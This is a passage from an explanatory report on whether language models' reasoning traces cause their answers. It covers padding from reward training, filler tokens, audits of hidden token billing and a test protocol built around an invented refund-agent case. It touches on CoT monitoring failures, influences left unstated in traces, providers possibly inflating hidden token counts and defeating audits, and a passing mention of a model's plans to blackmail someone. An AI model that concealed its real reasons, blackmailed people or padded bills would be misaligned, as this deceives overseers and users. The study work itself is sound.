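The length bias makes wrong answers longer but favours shorter right answers, so it does not by itself explain why a model keeps re-checking an answer that was already correct. When a model writes "Wait", it has no certain way to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. A habit strengthened on wrong answers might therefore plausibly carry over to right ones, but neither team tested this.

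Wrong answers tend to be much longer than right ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces averaged 3,204 tokens for right answers on MATH-500 and 10,436 for wrong ones. This is weak evidence for the length bias, because hard questions lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, shows a similar pattern, with 529 tokens for right answers and 1,107 for wrong ones. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would be more informative.

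On easy questions, GRPO often has no effect on length. If all eight answers in a group are right, their rewards all equal the group mean and every answer scores zero, so a correct answer of 6,000 tokens scores the same as one of 300. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated eight answers to each problem in two popular sets of training questions. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the model learned nothing from the rest.

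The exact shares vary by model, but the pattern fits the evidence from earlier sections. Reasoning is most often padding on questions a model can answer without it, and these are also where GRPO is least likely to shorten a correct answer. When Mu and colleagues added a reward for answers shorter than the rest of their group on such questions, reasoning became more efficient with no loss of overall performance.

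### A reward for the final answer alone

Most of this training rewards only the final answer. The reward doesn't identify the sentence after which the answer stopped changing, so the model gets no direct signal that it could have ended its reasoning there.

Training also penalises re-checking very little. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a 500-token check corrects a wrong answer in two cases out of 100, spoils a right one in one and changes nothing in the other 97. The check raises the average reward by 0.01. If length doesn't lower the reward, training should favour writing the check every time. GRPO's bias towards short right answers discourages the check, but only when some answers in the group are wrong. This small gain seems the best explanation for why models repeatedly check a correct answer, and it is consistent with the small losses in accuracy that researchers saw when they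 stopped models early.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, describe the same pattern, in which models write needlessly long reasoning for a slightly better chance of being right. They changed the reward to see how much of that length would disappear. Their method, GR³, multiplies the reward by

1 / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ is the length of the answer, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, chosen here for illustration, a right answer of average length earns 0.50, one half as long earns 0.67 and one twice as long earns 0.33. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length. Simply subtracting a penalty for length works less well because a model can then raise its score by writing a very short wrong answer.

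The table compares GR³ with ordinary GRPO, fixed length caps and another method that penalises long correct answers, all after 800 training steps.

| Training method | AIME 2024: score / tokens | MATH-500: score / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0 / 12,885 | 87.2 / 5,788 |
| Cap of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 / 3,419 | 86.5 / 1,438 |
| Cap of about 8,000 tokens | 34.8 / 6,684 | 87.6 / 2,918 |
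| Penalty on long right answers | 41.3 / 10,412 | 60.5 / 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 / 8,760 | 88.7 / 2,405 |

On MATH-500, GR³ removed 58% of the tokens without lowering the score. Much of that text therefore came from how ordinary training rewards the model, and the problems didn't require it. On the harder AIME problems, the 4,000-token cap lowered the score by 8.5 points. GR³ raised the AIME score by three points, but that could be chance because the set has only 30 problems.

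The penalty on long right answers and the tighter cap led to traces of nearly the same length on MATH-500, but the score with the penalty was 26 points lower. Two models can therefore write equally short traces and differ greatly in whether they kept the useful parts. As with the pruned traces discussed earlier, retraining also produces a new model, so these results are better evidence of why the text was there than of what it did in the original traces.

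### Learned habits and trace length

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen text that a model already sometimes writes. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. The base model already wrote "Aha!", "Wait" and remarks about verifying the problem. R1-Zero did so more often, but responses with such remarks were not necessarily more accurate. Developers also train smaller models to imitate the traces of larger ones, and the smaller models learn the re-checks as part of the style, whether or not they help.

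If models adjust their reasoning to the problem, easy problems should produce short traces. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this in mazes, where they could measure difficulty exactly. They defined difficulty as the number of operations needed by A*, a standard search algorithm that explores a maze cell by cell. They then trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with the correct path and the log of an A* search, which served as the reasoning trace.

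On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its trace roughly followed the difficulty. Palod and colleagues also gave it 100 grids with no walls. It produced a valid path from start to goal for only five, and on some of the easiest it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit. On mazes from a different generator, the link between length and difficulty disappeared. A companion study, *Beyond Semantics* (2025), reports a correlation of 0.02 for mazes unlike those in training. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data more than how much computation it needs.

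An empty grid is easy for A* but unfamiliar to a model that has seen only mazes with walls. The model also failed on most of these grids, so its long traces were not padding added to an answer it already had. It had learned only by imitation, on symbols instead of ordinary language, and large reasoning models may behave differently. They do seem to adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem to some extent. By Fatemi's figures, the Qwen model averaged 3,204 tokens for right answers on MATH-500 and 6,953 on the harder AIME problems.

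Reasoning traces can be longer on average for harder questions, but the length of a single trace can be a poor guide to difficulty. A model might write 5,000 tokens because a question is hard, because its wording is unusual or because similar questions in training came with long solutions. Length alone therefore doesn't show that the reasoning affected the answer.

### Meaningless tokens that help

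Filler tokens, such as the rows of dots described earlier, are not padding, because they can help a model answer a question even though they contain no information about it.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a chat model's reasoning with dots and found that the dots gave no benefit. As Brauer and colleagues recount, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in 2024 that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only on problems that split into parallel parts and after training designed for the purpose. Greenblatt later found gains in commercial models without such training. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens.

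Reasoning models can benefit from filler too. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 an empty reasoning trace, so it had to answer without thinking in words. Filler raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 46%. They also gave it examples and told it to write the filler itself, which it did in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, accuracy rose from about 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens.

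Researchers translated DeepSeek V3's activations into the words or numbers that each layer favoured, to see what happens at the filler dots. Without filler, the intermediate values of a calculation appeared one after another in successive layers at the position where the model gave its answer. With filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. In ordinary written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots seem to give the model more room for its usual silent calculation, rather than a place to work through the steps in hidden words.

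Some gains are harder to interpret. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested up to 17 kinds of filler on 13 recent models and three tasks. Accuracy rose by as much as 13 percentage points, but the effect varied by model, task and filler. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the fillers that hurt most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. Lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy to almost zero because the model stopped using the short answer format.

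In one test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question. The filler still improved performance on multiplication problems given without examples. The model could not have been working on the question at those positions, so some of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps a change in how the model distributes its attention.

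This sensitivity may explain why *Think Fast*, which averaged over many benchmarks and used only counting sequences, found no overall effect. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with a few clear intermediate values and showed the model examples that already contained filler.

There is little evidence that models repeat themselves because phrases like "let me double-check" give them useful room to compute. Ballon and colleagues replaced partial traces with random tokens of the same length and found almost no benefit. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B with filler. The model came to use certain tokens much more often than others, but they brought no lasting gain in accuracy. If repeated checks helped in this way, forced answers should also keep changing while the model writes the checks, but late in a trace they usually don't.

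### Paying for hidden reasoning

Many companies charge for reasoning tokens without showing them to the customer. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 used about 25 reasoning tokens for every token of its answer. At the 2025 price of $40 per million tokens, the hidden reasoning behind a 1,000-token answer would have cost about $1, compared with four cents for the answer.

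This may give a provider a motive to leave padding in place or overstate its amount. Sun and colleagues distinguish between reporting tokens that the model never wrote and adding cheap text, such as repeated steps, to the trace. They also include a hidden instruction to think in as many steps as possible. They argue that a provider could do these things, but report no case of a provider doing them.

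They propose several kinds of audit. One would predict the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer, and flag bills that are far too high. The length is hard to predict because it varies so much. In their test on R1's traces, simple neural networks came within 25% of the true length less than 30% of the time.

The same group also developed *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which the provider computes a numerical fingerprint of every hidden token, combines the fingerprints into a single code and gives that code to an outside auditor. The auditor requests a random sample of fingerprints and checks that they match the code, so the provider can't change the fingerprints afterwards. A small classifier then judges whether the sampled text is relevant to the answer. In the team's own tests, the system detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth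 of the tokens were fake. In *Token Inflation* (May 2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues found that dishonest providers could defeat CoIn and two other proposed audits.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would not detect padding. If a model checks a correct sum for the fourth time, those tokens would pass the audit because they are real and relevant to the answer, even though removing them would change nothing. An accurate bill can therefore include a lot of text that had no effect.

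Billing is also a weak explanation for why models write such text. Much of the evidence for padding comes from open-weight models that researchers ran on their own machines, where nobody was paying by the token. Real tokens also use the provider's computing time, and Baherwani and colleagues point out that serving costs give providers a reason to keep output concise. The income from hidden tokens might make a company less eager to remove padding, but none of these studies shows that it has.

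### When longer reasoning pays

Longer reasoning can greatly improve results, especially when a model has to plan. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a system in which one model, the planner, divides a task among helpers that search the web, run code or read files. They switched reasoning on and off separately for the planner and the helpers. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in every role, the percentages of correct answers were:

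| Which parts reason | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | GAIA (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 42.4 | 12.7 |
| Helpers only | 25.0 | 41.9 | 15.8 |
| Planner only | 55.0 | 58.6 | 23.0 |
| Planner and helpers | 55.0 | 58.6 | 24.8 |

Once the planner was reasoning, adding reasoning to the helpers made almost no difference. Reasoning added about six seconds per question when only the helpers did it, compared with 0.6 seconds for the planner. It also reduced the planner's average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1, which offset some of the time spent reasoning. The planner could choose not to use a tool, which the earlier test of tool selection did not allow.

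These comparisons switch a whole trace on or off, so they can't show how much of it was padding. A planner might gain 35 points on AIME from a few important steps, even if most of its trace is repetition.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, compared a short and a long reasoning allowance for agents that work through many steps. With Gemma 4 31B, the long allowance raised success from 68.3% to 73.0% on programming problems and from 91.8% to 95.0% on MATH-500. On customer-service conversations for a shop, success was 70.0% with either allowance, but that test had only 40 conversations. The programming gain was six problems out of 126, so it could be chance. The mathematics gain is somewhat firmer, at 16 problems out of 500. In both the programming and mathematics tests, the short and long runs started from the same first drafts, so differences in the drafts can't explain the gains.

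To find out where longer reasoning helps, Yan and colleagues copied an agent's situation partway through a task and finished the task twice, once with a low limit on reasoning at that step and once with a high one. They compared the final results because the benefit may appear only in later steps. For example, an agent that thinks briefly about conflicting calendar entries might save the wrong one and need two more steps to fix it, while an agent that thinks for longer might save the right one the first time.

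They trained a small controller on these pairs to choose the allowance at each step. On programming problems, it did at least as well as always using the long allowance, while using about half as many tokens. When they shuffled the training results across situations, success fell by 7.9 percentage points. The controller had apparently learned something about which situations call for more reasoning, using only what was visible before the agent began to think.

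## Judging a single case: order of tests, sample sizes and verdicts

Judging whether a particular piece of reasoning caused the decision that followed it takes more than one kind of test, all run on the same model and prompt. Benchmark averages can't settle a single case, and each kind of test can mislead in its own way. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard for checking such tests when nobody knows the model's real computation. The best substitute is to see whether tests with different weaknesses agree.

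Even then, the result describes probabilities. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, explain why an experiment that changes the input can't establish what happened in a single run. If the decision flips after the change, it may have flipped by chance. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most probable token, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a small change to the input can alter one early word and send the rest of the text down a different path.

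### The order of the tests

The tester should first fix the model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for scoring a decision. It also helps to choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 10 percentage points, before seeing any results. The tests then run in this order:

1. **Measure the decision rate with and without reasoning.** Run the prompt many times as normal and many times with reasoning turned off or an empty trace.
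2. **Force the decision at several prefixes.** Cut the original trace at 10 to 20 evenly spaced points, including one just before it first states the decision. Repeat this on a few other traces.
3. **Resample where the decision moves.** Let the model continue freely from just before and just after the sentence where the forced decision changes.
4. **Remove the suspected padding.** Delete all of it at once and force the decision again.
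5. **Use probes or steering only if activations are available.**

The first test is often enough. If the model makes the same decision in nearly every run, with or without reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning. But equal rates in the middle of the range are inconclusive. If an agent approves in half of its runs both with and without reasoning, each trace might still determine the outcome of its own run, with half the traces arguing for approval and half against. Forcing decisions at successive points in each trace would reveal this, because the approval rate would start near 50% and end near 0% or 100%, depending on the trace.

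The third test needs fresh samples. A tester who picks the sentence with the largest jump and measures that jump on the same data will usually overstate its size, because chance helped the sentence rank first. Bürger and colleagues avoid this by selecting cases with one batch of traces and measuring them with a second.

Probes and steering come last because neither can show by itself that the words caused the decision. But a tester with access to activations can check whether a fact in the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning. On some cases in a thyroid-diagnosis task, Qwen3-8B gave the correct diagnosis more often when the prompt stated the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues took traces written without that fact and found the point where each trace's answer had settled. They added the fact to the prompt and recomputed only the answer, holding the trace's stored activations fixed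 so that the fact couldn't change how the model processed the reasoning. The fact had only about 7% of its usual effect. Most of its influence therefore seems to pass through the reasoning, although the traces almost never gave the patient's sex as a reason.

### How many runs

If all 100 runs give the same decision, the true rate of the other decision could still be about 3%, because an event with that rate fails to appear in 100 runs about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For *n* runs, this upper limit is about 3/*n*, so showing that a model makes a decision less than 1% of the time without reasoning takes about 300 runs in which it never makes that decision. If the API reports token probabilities and a single token reveals the decision, one forced answer gives the rate directly.

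Comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, takes roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs per condition. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Near a rate of 50%, the formula gives:

| Difference to detect | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 40 points | 21 |
| 20 points | 95 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |

Differences are easier to detect when the rates are near 0% or 100%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, for example, takes only about 140 runs per condition.

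Small samples also produce false alarms. Bürger and colleagues calculate that when there is no real difference, a test with 100 runs per condition shows a rise of eight points or more up to 14% of the time. With 1,000 runs, this happens about 0.02% of the time.

Reasoning counts as idle only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two rates lies inside the margin chosen at the start. A non-significant result is not enough. If both rates come out at 50%, the interval extends 14 points either way with 100 runs per condition and 7 points with 390, so only the larger sample can rule out a 10-point effect.

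Starting with a small batch can save most of this work. For each case, Bürger and colleagues first sampled 200 traces in the condition they had altered. They dropped the case if the apparent effect was below three points, and otherwise sampled up to 2,000. This usually cut the computation by a factor of two to five, but carried a risk of up to 9% of dropping a case whose true effect was eight points. The tester should set the size of each batch in advance, because checking after every few runs and stopping at the first significant result produces many more false alarms.

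### What the tests cost

The estimate below assumes a 5,000-token trace, a 20-token decision, and a forced decision that changes about 30% of the way through the trace.

| Test | Runs | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rate with reasoning | 400 | 2,000,000 |
| Decision rate without reasoning | 400 | 8,000 |
| Forced decisions, 50 at each of 11 points | 550 | 11,000 |
| Resampling, 200 before and 200 after one sentence | 400 | 1,400,000 |
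| Decisions with and without the suspected padding | 800 | 16,000 |

The total is about 3.4 million output tokens, or $34 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The model also processes about 4.5 million tokens of prefixes, plus the prompt each time, but a system that stores shared prefixes processes most of these only once.

Nearly all the output comes from the runs in which the model writes out its reasoning. Resampling 100 times from each of 200 sentences would take about 50 million tokens, so it makes sense to find the important points with forced decisions first. Looking for a five-point effect would also take many tokens, nearly eight million for the normal runs alone.

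### An invented refund case

The figures in this example are invented. An agent answers emails for an electronics shop that gives refunds within 30 days, or within 90 days if the item is faulty. A customer writes 34 days after buying headphones. She says she no longer wants them and mentions in passing that the left side crackles. The agent writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and issues the refund. An auditor wants to know whether the reasoning caused the refund, and sets 10 points as the smallest difference that matters.

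With no reasoning, the forced decision is a refund in 12 of 50 samples. It is still only 14 of 50 after 1,000 tokens of the original trace, but 47 of 50 after 1,500, and it stays between 46 and 49 from there on. Cutting after each sentence in between, the auditor traces the jump to "A crackling speaker is a fault, so the 90-day limit applies", which ends at token 1,450. The other tests give these counts:

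| Test | Condition | Refunds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reasoning | Reasoning on | 328 of 400 | 82% |
| Whole reasoning | Reasoning off | 92 of 400 | 23% |
| Resampling | From just before the fault sentence | 158 of 200 | 79% |
| Resampling | From just after the fault sentence | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Removal | Complete trace | 384 of 400 | 96% |
| Removal | Nothing after the fault sentence | 378 of 400 | 94.5% |

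Reasoning raises the refund rate by 59 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 53 to 65. Out of every 100 normal runs, 82 end in a refund, and at most 23 of those would have done so without reasoning. At least 59 of the 82, or 72%, therefore depended on the reasoning. Epidemiologists call this share the excess fraction, and Bürger and colleagues use it to measure the influence of facts in a prompt.

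The fault sentence has a much smaller effect than the 66-point jump in the forced decisions suggests. Resampling shows a difference of only 16 points (interval 10 to 22). When the auditor removes the sentence, the model still brings up the fault rule in 165 of 200 continuations. It issues a refund in 154 of those, but in only four of the other 35. Sorting continuations by what they say can bias this comparison, as with the plans to blackmail Kyle, but the result suggests that the refund depends on the fault rule and that the model usually thinks of the rule even without the sentence.

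Removing the last 3,550 tokens lowers the refund rate by 1.5 points, with an interval from a 4.4-point fall to a 1.4-point rise. The interval is well inside the margin, so the auditor can call this text padding, even though it makes up 71% of the trace.

The verdict is that only the early part of the reasoning was decisive. The auditor can report that reasoning raised the probability of a refund from 23% to 82%, and that the first 1,450 tokens of this trace were enough to make a refund very likely. It would be too strong to say that the sentence about crackling caused the refund, because the model reaches the same decision in 79% of continuations that start without it.

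### From results to a verdict

| Verdict | Pattern of results | Commonest false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning decisive | Rates with and without reasoning clearly differ, or different traces pull the forced decision to opposite sides. The decision settles late. | The sentence with the largest jump is the cause. |
| Reasoning decisive only early | The same evidence of an effect, but the forced decision settles early and removing all the later text changes nothing. | The whole trace is idle, because most of it is padding. |
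| Reasoning idle | Both rates are close to 0% or both close to 100%, and the forced decision is the same at every prefix. | The reasons in the trace must be false. |
| Result ambiguous | The interval extends beyond the chosen margin, or the tests disagree. | No significant difference means no effect. |

Li and colleagues found the first false reading in their own data. They had predicted that certain jumps in the answer's probability would mark causally important steps, but their cutting experiment contradicted this. They suggest that such a jump shows when the answer becomes fixed, and that the text just before it may already be enough for the model to reach the same answer.

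Tests can disagree for reasons worth reporting. If the decision rates with and without reasoning match, but the rate dips when the decision is forced mid-trace, the model has probably raised a doubt and then settled it, as in the Quintana Roo example. The tester should report this explanation instead of calling the result ambiguous.

A verdict of "decisive" also doesn't mean the trace contains the real reasons. In the thyroid cases, Qwen3-8B gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without reasoning, so the reasoning was necessary. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses on average, and this influence was almost never stated in the traces.

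### When the trace is hidden or summarised

A user with only API access can still run the first test, because it needs only the final decisions, not the trace. If the API allows reasoning to be turned off, the user can compare the two rates as before. The user should ask for only the decision, so that the model doesn't reason in its visible reply, and check that the API reports zero reasoning tokens.

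If reasoning can't be turned off, the user can compare the lowest and highest settings. Suppose the refund agent issues a refund in 80% of runs with 300 tokens of reasoning and in 82% with 5,000. The extra reasoning then has little effect on average, but the first 300 tokens might have mattered a lot.

Changing the prompt gives more information. Bürger and colleagues measure four rates, with and without a fact in the prompt and with and without reasoning. In the refund case, the user would delete the customer's remark about crackling. Suppose this lowers the refund rate from 82% to 9% with reasoning and from 23% to 6% without. The remark then raises the rate by 73 points with reasoning and 17 without, so most of its effect depends on the agent's reasoning. This would be good evidence about the decision even though the user never sees the trace.

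A summary of the trace can't replace the trace itself in these tests. It may omit the sentence that mattered, and pasting an edited summary into the prompt shows only how the model responds to new text from the user. Without the real trace, the user can't force decisions at prefixes, so they can't reach the verdict "decisive only early". They also have to treat equal rates near 50% as ambiguous.

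### When measuring changes the mechanism

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) raises an objection that applies to all of these tests. A model may use its reasoning in an ordinary run but stop using it when a researcher interferes. The experiment would then show how the model responds to interference, which may differ from how it normally works.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B added three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 435 + 111, the trace was "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". Researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model's next result was 641. The model followed the altered number in 21.1% of 256 such problems, which suggests it mostly ignored this step.

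They then copied in attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, from runs on other problems with no altered numbers. With information flowing as it does in a normal run, the model now followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. When the patterns came from runs that did contain an altered number, the rate was 14.7%, so copying alone doesn't explain the rise. The model seems to have shifted its attention away from a number that didn't fit.

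This is a serious problem for tests that alter a single step, because it makes a step look unused when the model may normally use it. In an example from the paper's appendix, the sum 511 appears twice, once as a result and once at the start of the next step. Changing only the first copy affected the next result in 9.4% of cases, and changing only the second affected it in 21.1%. When Kang and colleagues changed both, the model followed the altered number every time. The contradiction between the copies, more than the false number itself, seems to have made the model look elsewhere for the number. As a partial remedy, a tester who alters a fact should therefore alter every copy of it. Resampling largely avoids the problem, because the model writes its own continuation and has no inserted error to work around.

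Reading what a model writes after an edit also helps. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of 60 hand-labelled traces and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In another 10%, it added an odd extra step that brought the sum back to the right total, and in 13.3% it reasoned with the error but still gave the correct answer. A test that scored only the final answer would treat the open corrections and the unexplained reversals alike, although only the reversals clearly suggest that the model got the answer from somewhere else.

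Part of the objection remains, because turning reasoning off is also an interference, and a model might find another route to a decision that it normally reaches through its reasoning. "Idle" should therefore mean only that the decision didn't need the text. These tests can't show that the model made no use of the text in the original run. Kang and colleagues cite work in which changing a model's internal representations activated a normally dormant pathway, so a steering vector can also produce the opposite error, making something look like a cause when it ordinarily isn't one.

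The size of the problem outside arithmetic is unknown. The model could probably do these sums without reasoning, the researchers standardised the traces, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern. Copying attention patterns also interferes with the model, so 73.3% isn't the natural rate either. The output probabilities also showed that the model often computed the original and the altered result at the same time and gave some weight to each. The verdicts in the table are therefore ranges on a scale, and a tester should always report the measured difference with the label.

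### What one prompt says about others

Running one prompt four hundred times gives evidence only about that prompt. Models can be very sensitive to wording, so Bürger and colleagues report an average effect only when more than five cases qualify. Results can differ even between very similar prompts. In the addition experiment, the traces differed only in their numbers, yet the model followed an altered step on some problems and ignored it on others.

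To draw conclusions about refund requests in general, the auditor would need a random sample of the requests the agent receives. The rule for runs with no exception also applies to prompts. If 10 randomly chosen requests all get the same verdict, up to 26% of requests could still deserve a different one. With 30 requests the limit is about 10%, and with 60 it is about 5%. An auditor with 1,600 runs would therefore learn far more about the agent by testing 40 requests 40 times each than by testing one request 1,600 times.

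The auditor probably can't infer much about easier requests from the headphones case. If a customer asks for a refund after 10 days, the policy settles the matter at once, and the agent may well approve it every time without reasoning. Measuring the rate without reasoning takes only 8,000 output tokens for 400 runs, so the auditor can use it to choose which requests to study further. A verdict also applies only to the model version and system prompt that the auditor tested. If either changes, the auditor should measure the two basic decision rates again before relying on the old result.
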